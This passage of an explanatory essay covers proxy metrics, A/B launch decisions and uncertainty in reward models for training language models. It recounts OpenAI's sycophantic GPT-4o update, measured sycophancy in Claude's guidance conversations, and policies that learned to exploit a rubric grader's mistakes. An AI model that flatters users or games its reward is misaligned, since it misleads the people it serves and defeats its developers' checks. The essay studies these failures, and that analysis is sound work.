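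The paper reports that the index and the 63-day results agreed about 95% of the time. High agreement is easy to reach when most new versions have no significant effect, and 79% had none after 63 days. The index showed no significant effect for 86.5%, and that difference alone limits agreement to 92.5%, below the reported figure. The launch figures are more informative. Of the versions that would have been launched based on the index, 79% also had a significant benefit after 63 days, and the index identified 65% of all the versions with such a benefit. No version that proved significantly harmful would have been launched.

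Zhang and colleagues argue that speed makes up for the missed improvements. A team that finds 65% of them needs about 53% more tests to find the same number, but two-week tests could let it run four times as many. This argument works well for routine changes. However, 63 days is a short period for measuring long-term effects, and the first 14 of those days are part of the outcome the index predicts.

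Most of the workshop's participants thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. The exceptions are concentrated in a few areas, including pricing and content quality. Sigerson and colleagues describe two cases of the second kind:

- Facebook removed some quality rules from the ranking for a random group of users, including rules against clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures. After two years, they were less active.
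- YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of the comparison group.

A two-week test would have favoured clickbait both times. So an index that is usually right across hundreds of routine tests may be unreliable for the next test of clickbait, where there was already reason to doubt that engagement reflects value.

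The index's confidence interval can hide this risk because it covers sampling error but not the possibility that the prediction model is wrong. The interval is also often much narrower than one based on the long-term metric, since predictions vary less from user to user than real outcomes do. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, estimates of long-term effects from observational data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few are useful for checking an index.

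### Blending the proxy with the north star

Sometimes a test measures the north star as well as the proxy, and the two disagree. Chou, who works at Netflix, proposes deciding by a weighted average,

a · (effect on proxy) + (1 − a) · (effect on north star).

For large enough tests, the best weights are approximately proportional to

(Σ + (1 + z²) · 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ.

Σ is the covariance matrix of the true effects, and Γ contains the covariance of each metric's true effect with the north star's. Ω is the noise from a single user, n is the number of users per group, and z is the threshold for significance. As n grows, the noise term shrinks and the weight moves to the north star. This shift also corrects the fault in Chou's simulation, where larger tests of the proxy alone led to more launches of useless changes.

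Chou applied the formula to 15 Netflix tests with 50 new versions. The north star was an outcome he calls plays, and the proxy was clicks. About 60% of the new versions had a significant effect on clicks and 25% on plays. The calculated weights were:

| Users per group | Clicks | Plays |
|---|---|---|
| Under about 2 million | 100% | 0% |
| 5 million (typical test) | 52% | 48% |
| 25 million (largest tests) | about 10% | about 90% |

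The blend had a higher expected return than either metric alone at every size, but that return was estimated from the fitted model, not measured from launches made with the blend. Netflix has used a related method in practice. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how the company compared several launch rules on 123 past tests, then adopted a new proxy that it had since computed for 257 tests.

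### Groups that the average hides

A proxy can be right on average but wrong for some users. Suppose a change makes new users watch more because they enjoy it, and heavy users watch more because they can't find what they want. Total viewing time is then a misleading measure only for the heavy users.

Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, proposes a check for this. It divides users into segments and counts how often the proxy's effect in a segment has the opposite sign from the overall long-term effect. This fragility rate is part of a reliability score,

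0.6 × correlation + 0.2 × share of tests with the right sign + 0.2 × (1 − fragility rate),

with the correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Amudala built 50 simulated tests from advertising data and 30 from video recommendations. The best proxies had a fragility rate of 13% for advertising and 68% for video, yet they got the overall sign right in 100% and 97% of the tests.

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because launching everything would have done just as well. The long-term effect was positive in all 50 advertising tests and 29 of the 30 video tests. Choosing a proxy by the score also gave the same result as choosing by correlation alone.

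The fragility rate is also flawed because it compares each group's proxy with the long-term result for everyone. If a change harms one group and the proxy correctly falls for that group, the method still counts the group as fragile. A better check would compare the proxy with the long-term result within each group and allow for noise, since small groups often show the wrong sign by chance.

Even a simple breakdown of a metric by topic can be useful. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a 2026 report in which Anthropic measured sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. It was especially common in two topics, appearing in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Launch reviewers who saw only the overall rate could miss a version that made these conversations worse.

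### Asking the decision-maker about trade-offs

The methods so far assume the north star is the right objective and measure how well other metrics predict it. But the people in charge often care about several outcomes and have never decided how much of one they would give up for another.

Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, propose learning these trade-offs by asking for comparisons. A manager might have to choose between a result with 1% more use and no change in complaints, and a result with no change in use and 3% fewer complaints. Neither result has to come from a real test. The program assumes that an unknown function g gives the value of each result to the manager, and that the manager prefers result y₁ to result y₂ with probability

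Φ( (g(y₁) − g(y₂)) / (√2 λ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and λ measures how error-prone the answers are. Each answer updates a probability distribution over g.

To choose the next question, the program looks for the pair with the highest value of

E[ max(g(y₁), g(y₂)) ],

which is the expected value of getting whichever result the manager turns out to prefer. For replies A and B in the table near the start, this was 7. Lin and colleagues prove that, if the manager makes no errors, this rule picks the question with the highest value of information. They also limit the questions to results that past tests suggest are achievable, so that the manager doesn't spend time on impossible choices.

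In simulations, the method consistently found better designs than the alternatives, except for an optimiser that was given the true trade-offs. The simulated decision-makers answered 75 questions and gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. One session of 75 questions worked about as well as three sessions of 25, so a team could ask all the questions at once. Lin and colleagues name A/B testing as a use, but their main test problems included designing safer cars, and no real managers took part. *LILO* (2025) extends this line of work to feedback in ordinary language.

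The answers show what one decision-maker wants, and a manager whose bonus depends on growth may value it highly. If several people answer separately, the spread of their trade-offs can serve as a rough probability distribution for the launch decision.

### Launch, hold or gather more evidence

Suppose a new version of an app raises use by 1.2% but lowers satisfaction, according to a survey. Let w be the number of points of use that the team would give up to avoid losing one point of satisfaction. The value of launching is then

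change in use + w × change in satisfaction.

After asking several managers and looking at old tests, the team gives w a 40% chance of being 1, a 30% chance of being 2 and a 30% chance of being 5. The table shows the value of launching for three possible falls in satisfaction.

| Change in satisfaction | If w is 1 | If w is 2 | If w is 5 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2% | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Launch |
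| −0.4% | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.8 | Depends on w |
| −1.3% | −0.1 | −1.4 | −5.3 | Hold |

In the first and last rows, the decision is the same whatever w is, so the team doesn't need to determine w. In the middle row, launching has an expected value of 0.2.

A standard analysis would make the middle case look safe, even though there is a 30% chance that w is 5 and launching is worth −0.8. Suppose the standard errors are 0.05 points for use and 0.02 for satisfaction, and the team fixes w at its average of 2.5. The 95% confidence interval for the value of launching then runs from 0.06 to 0.34, so the estimate is significantly positive.

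Adding more users to the test would hardly help. Even perfect measurements of both effects would almost never change the decision, so they would raise its expected value by less than 0.0001. Knowing w would raise the expected value from 0.2 to 0.44, because the team would then launch only if w was 1 or 2.

In practice, evidence about w is imperfect and takes time. Suppose a three-month study of an earlier change, one that also lowered satisfaction, can indicate whether w is 5 and is right 80% of the time. The study has a 38% chance of indicating that w is 5, in which case the team should not launch. Following its result has an expected value of 0.304 over a full year. If the team counts only the next 12 months, its options are:

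| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never launch | 0 |
| Launch now and keep the change | 0.20 |
| Hold for three months, then follow the study | 0.23 |
| Launch now, then withdraw if the study says so | 0.28 |

If withdrawing the launch later loses nothing, the team should launch now and keep the option to withdraw. If withdrawing loses more than about 0.13 points, for example because users who have lost trust don't come back, the team should hold until the study is finished, unless the study takes more than about four months, because by then the team has given up too much of the year's benefit. In the middle case, the team should gather evidence about w, and whether to launch in the meantime depends on how reversible the launch is.

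### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which caused the model to flatter users, combined a new reward for thumbs-up ratings with better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have made the model sycophantic only when combined.

OpenAI's review of a new model had four main parts:

- **Offline evaluations** scored the model on fixed sets of questions, in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. OpenAI treated these scores as a proxy for usefulness.
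- **Expert testers** talked to the model at length, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks".
- **Safety evaluations** could block a launch, but mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users.
- **A small A/B test** followed the safety checks.

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly cover it, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The offline and A/B results were good, and the only reason to hold back the update was that some testers thought the model felt slightly off, so OpenAI launched it.

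Even a vague impression can be enough evidence to justify holding back an update. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault that the metrics miss, and that testers feel uneasy about 70% of the faulty updates and 20% of the good ones. Their unease then raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 28%. The company should hold the update back if launching a faulty one does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as launching a good one does good. The A/B result barely changes this calculation when the possible fault is flattery, because users may like a flattering model at least as much as an honest one.

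The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The launch was therefore technically easy to reverse, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI later acknowledged that many people used it for deeply personal advice.

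In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Joanne Jang, then its head of model behaviour, said OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert suspects that the thumbs data trained a separate reward model that was too easy to overoptimise. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), he adds that engineers naturally trust a measurement over a gut feeling, and that a long list of good scores makes it easy to forget what nobody measured.

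In its fuller account, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, and to do so based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy to its deployment evaluations, give hands-on testing more weight in final decisions, and let some users try certain models early and give direct feedback.

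OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward. On a fixed set of conversations, the average score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The A/B result is stronger evidence because it comes from real conversations. But if the grader used in training also judged those responses, neither result would reflect the kinds of flattery it misses.

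In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* described work with more than 170 mental health experts. The company reported that an update to ChatGPT produced 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards for people in distress. It also created new evaluation sets for that launch.

These changes improve what OpenAI measures, but the GPT-5 card's section on sycophancy doesn't mention OpenAI blocking any launch because of testers' impressions. OpenAI came closer to what it promised when it cancelled the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the reported reasons included failed honesty tests. A failed test is still a measurement, though, so that decision was easier than blocking a launch on testers' impressions alone.

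## Why few teams do this

Researchers have published many ways to estimate uncertainty about a reward, but AI companies rarely report using one. According to the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the most common kind of reward model is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a single score.

### What companies report using

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the clearest example of a related method in a released model. For reinforcement learning, the company used rewards from weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback, the results of running code, and known answers to mathematics problems. Weight averaging may have made the reward more accurate, but it gave policy training no measure of disagreement among the reward models.

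Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes Gemma 4's post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, apart from a new thinking mode. That description doesn't name a reward model, and Google DeepMind may or may not have kept weight averaging.

Apple has used something closer to an uncertainty estimate, though not in the reward itself. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports that human graders disagreed on about 20–30% of a sample of comparisons, usually for subjective, difficult or obscure prompts. Apple therefore trained a second reward model with extra outputs that predict how consistent the graders' labels are. For example, one output predicts whether graders prefer the response with the higher predicted helpfulness. An algorithm then selected prompts for reinforcement learning by picking the ones with the most consistent labels from each group of similar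 prompts.

The new set of prompts raised results on five automatic benchmarks by 4% to 10%, and user satisfaction by 1.3% to 2.0%. Apple compared it with an earlier set of prompts, so some of the gain may have come from other differences. The method also avoids doubtful objectives instead of handling them, so the model gets less practice on the subjective prompts that users still send.

Companies publish little about their reward pipelines, so a report that doesn't mention uncertainty is weak evidence that the company ignored it. The published reports show that two large companies have used related methods, but they don't show how common these methods are.

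### Memory and computing time

Banerjee and colleagues report that ten separate 2-billion-parameter reward models together take up about 90 GB of memory, while one shared model with ten small heads takes up 9.34 GB.

Computing time differs in much the same way. The table estimates what it costs to score one million responses with a reward model of 12 billion parameters, the size of a Gemma 3 model that takes up 24 GB. The estimate assumes that

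- each prompt and response together have 1,000 tokens, or word pieces
- scoring takes two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token
- a rented graphics processor (GPU) performs 400 trillion operations per second and costs $3 an hour.

| | One model | Five full models | One model with five small heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for parameters | 24 GB | 120 GB | 24 GB |
| GPU time | 17 hours | 83 hours | 17 hours |
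| Cost | $50 | $250 | $50 |

The five heads have fewer than 3 million parameters in total and run only once per response, so they add less than a second. Gleave and Irving calculated that 100,000 human comparisons would take more than four years of work, so even $250 is a small expense by comparison.

Scoring is also only one part of policy training. For each parameter and token, writing a response takes about two operations and learning from it takes about six. Scoring it with a reward model as large as the policy adds about two more, so using five such models instead of one raises the total by 80%, from about 10 operations to 18. If each reward model is a tenth of the policy's size, the increase is about 10%. Writing the responses is often the main bottleneck, according to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a guide to its training library TRL, so training time probably grows by less than these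 percentages.

The best-tested kind of ensemble, in which each member comes from a separate pretraining run, is far more expensive. Google DeepMind trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on 12 trillion tokens. At the same speed and price, a run of that size would take about 600,000 GPU-hours and cost $1.8 million, and an ensemble of five would need four extra runs. A team can avoid the extra runs by building its reward models on open models that different companies have already pretrained, but those models still share many errors.

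Options that need less compute have appeared since 2024. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) refines a trained reward model's scores with an add-on about 3% of the model's size. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a panel of graders only once, before policy training. Several frontier models score a set of sample responses on each criterion, and their median scores are used to train one smaller grader, which supplies the reward during policy training. Because the smaller grader is trained on medians, it gets no information about where the panel disagreed.

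Computing time matters more after release, when users are waiting. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) finds that deployed systems favour signals that need little computation, such as asking a model to state its confidence, and that methods needing many samples are mostly for offline tests. Such signals usually concern whether an answer is correct, not what the user wants.

Cost is a good reason not to run five large reward models, but it doesn't explain why so few teams add small heads to the one they already have.

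### Tooling

Common RLHF libraries expect one number per response. In TRL, a reward function returns a list with one number for each response, and a reward model loads with a single output. Ding's *Reward Loop* describes the same arrangement in verl, whose built-in method for reward models returns one score.

Engineers can supply several rewards, but the libraries combine them into one. TRL adds them up, with weights if the engineer provides them. In SWIFT, another library, an example on the manual's *Reward Model* page gives three rewards fixed weights of 0.1, 1 and 1.

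An engineer who passes five reward models to TRL this way has chosen to train on their mean, because GRPO removes the scale of the scores, so summing them has the same effect as averaging them.

The engineer can penalise disagreement with a short function that runs all five models and returns the mean minus a multiple of the variance. But some methods use the variance elsewhere in training, so an engineer has to modify the training algorithm. Banerjee and colleagues multiply the KL penalty by the variance, and Pan and colleagues use it to change the advantage.

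OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* describes a more flexible format, in which a reward function returns rewards for training, scores for filtering samples and extra values for the log. A team could log the ensemble's disagreement and watch whether it grows during training. TRL also accepts extra values for its log. It already records `reward_std`, but that measures how much rewards vary between responses, not how uncertain any one reward is.

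Default settings can also weaken an ensemble. TRL sets the KL penalty to zero by default, as is now common with GRPO, but Coste and colleagues' cautious ensembles needed a small penalty to be fully effective.

Tooling has improved. *RewardUQ* released its methods as an open-source Python package, and verl can send responses to several reward models through one address. Having no place to put the variance is now only a minor inconvenience for a simple penalty, but it is still an obstacle for methods that change the training loss.

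### What benchmarks measure

Banerjee and colleagues' ten reward models had the same training data and settings, but their scores for one answer to the question of who created Superman varied widely. Some of that variation may be harmless differences in the scores' zero points. The rest is uncertainty that a team with only one of these models could not see.

Leaderboards don't measure calibration either. The results tables in *RewardBench 2* (2025) have columns for factuality, instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus and ties, but none for calibration. If a developer adds an accurate range to every score without changing the scores, the model's results stay the same. *RewardUQ* offers measures that would credit good ranges, but they help only if leaderboards and buyers start to use them.

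Results also depend on when a model is tested. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on ordinary rubric rewards for 600 steps and tested it along the way. The table compares the model's best result at any point with its average over the last 200 steps.

| Benchmark | Best result | Late average | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70.8 | 67.4 | 3.4 |
| Second | 80.0 | 79.6 | 0.4 |
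| Third | 43.9 | 40.7 | 3.2 |
| Fourth | 55.2 | 53.8 | 1.5 |

The best of many results is partly due to luck, so the real declines were probably smaller. A team that tested only the final model would see a reasonable score and never learn that an earlier version was better. Yang and colleagues therefore measured quality throughout training, using a signal that wasn't part of the reward. Without such a test, a team can't tell whether a cautious reward has helped.

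### Targets, owners and skills

A launch review has to end in a decision, and a team's target is usually a single number. A manager who has promised 1% more use can't easily report a 70% chance that the change was worthwhile. The benefit of a cautious reward is also easy to overlook, because it is mostly failures that didn't happen, while any loss in the average score is visible at once.

Responsibility for the objective is also often divided. If one group trains the reward model, another trains the policy and a third decides whether to launch, the first group's uncertainty estimate is useful only if the other two act on it. These explanations are plausible, but nobody seems to have surveyed engineers about why they leave reward uncertainty out.

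The available evidence is about uncertainty in general. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020), a review of research from several fields, concluded that people who receive uncertainty estimates struggle to interpret them. It advised teams to find out what problem the estimate should solve and to test how they present it.

However, businesses sometimes insist on such estimates. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a meeting, based on one author's experience, in which a client refused to connect an AI system to its own software unless the system provided confidence estimates. The client's staff also assumed this would be trivial to add.

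That client wanted to know how far to trust a prediction, and its software could use the answer, for example to send doubtful cases to a person. Doubt about the objective is harder to pass on because engineers often have to raise it with the manager who set the target. Good test results can also outweigh it, as they did before the GPT-4o update.

Expertise is another barrier. Trivedi and Nord (2025), in *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that different fields use the same terms inconsistently. Even a "90% range" for a reward can have at least three meanings:

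- After conformal calibration, it contains the true rating for at least 90% of responses like the ones used to set it.
- In a Bayesian reward model, it contains the true reward with 90% probability, if the prior and the model are right.
- In an ensemble, it may be just the average plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation, with no guarantee of how often it contains the truth.

An engineer who treats these as equivalent could apply far too much caution, or too little.

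Calibration is also easy to mistake for usefulness. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that labelled data improves calibration but doesn't help a system distinguish its correct answers from its mistakes. The model that gave every scan a tumour probability of 4% had the same problem.

The use of uncertainty estimates in clinics remains limited, even though medicine has strong reasons to want them. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2025), a survey of research papers, attributes this to slow methods, poor or inaccessible data and a lack of shared code. Shared code and faster methods have lowered these barriers for reward models, but a team still needs someone who understands what the uncertainty ranges mean.

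### Choosing the range of objectives

Someone has to decide which objectives are possible and how likely each one is. In the launch example from the section on A/B tests, the team was unsure how much use it would give up to avoid losing a point of satisfaction. It gave the highest figure, 5, a probability of 30%, and launching had an expected value of 0.2. If another manager gives that figure a probability of 50% and reduces the other two in proportion, the expected value falls to −0.09 and the team should hold. The decision changes when the probability reaches about 44%, and the managers may have no data to show whether 30% or 50% is more accurate.

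An ensemble makes the choice less visible. Its candidates are the objectives that a few training runs happened to produce, and the engineer still has to choose how heavily to penalise disagreement between them. Wang and colleagues had a gold reward model to help choose the equivalent setting, δ, but a team outside an experiment has no such model.

A fixed objective has the same problem, because it gives one candidate a probability of 100%. In the launch example, that would mean choosing one trade-off without recording that anyone disagreed. Stating the probabilities at least shows the managers what they disagree about and whether the disagreement affects the decision. But this takes time, and better software doesn't help much with a disagreement about values.

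### The case for better objectives

Some critics think engineers should spend their time on other work. An early objection to *Human Compatible* was that uncertainty about the objective would complicate existing AI systems without a clear benefit. This was reasonable in 2019, when few products relied on learned rewards. Experiments have since shown that training on a learned reward can make a chatbot worse and that uncertainty estimates sometimes prevent this. But the estimates still have to help more than simpler precautions do.

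Simply training three policies the ordinary way and keeping the best might have worked as well as Banerjee and colleagues' weighted penalty, which cut the share of GPT-2 policies that were worse than the starting model from 29% to 5%. If the three policies fail independently, the chance that all of them are worse than the starting model is 0.29³, or about 2.4%. This approach takes three times as much policy training and requires a trustworthy test for choosing between the policies. A team with such a test may gain more from using it often than from modelling uncertainty about the objective.

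Critics also argue for improving the objective itself. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that models often exploit rewards because engineers compress a complicated aim into one number. It recommends separate signals for different qualities, feedback on individual steps and explicit rubrics.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives an example of what a better specification can fix. Rubicon-Preview, trained on rewards from a large collection of rubrics, improved on several tests of open-ended writing but got worse at following exact instructions. The paper instead generates a new rubric for each prompt, along with small programs that check firm requirements, and reports more consistent improvements. If a reward omits a requirement such as a word limit, an ensemble trained on that reward will omit it too, but a program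 that counts the words fixes the omission directly.

This approach goes furthest on verifiable tasks, because a known answer or a good test can replace a learned reward. Google DeepMind and Apple used known answers for mathematics but kept reward models for other requests, since no program can check whether advice to a grieving person was kind.

Better specifications also leave some uncertainty. Yang and colleagues note that it is hard to keep every criterion specific and checkable across a large dataset, so generic criteria end up in training. Using separate signals leaves uncertainty too, because libraries such as TRL add them up before training the policy, and someone still has to guess the weights.

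Even a well-written rubric needs a grader, and the grader can make mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured the effect of those mistakes by scoring the same responses twice with the same rubrics, once with the grader used in training and once with three stronger models. The second score counted a judgement only if all three models agreed. Because the rubrics were identical, any gap between the two scores came from the graders and not from the rubrics' wording. Policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all learned to exploit the training grader's mistakes. The true gap may be larger, because the three stronger models can share errors.

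Using more graders doesn't fully solve the problem, as Rentschler and Roberts found with their panel of four. When a team knows what its objective omits, correcting the objective is usually the better use of its time. When it doesn't know, an uncertainty estimate can help it find the omission, as envelope sampling did for the clinical notes, and the team can then correct the objective. This works only if the range of possible objectives includes one that exposes the fault.
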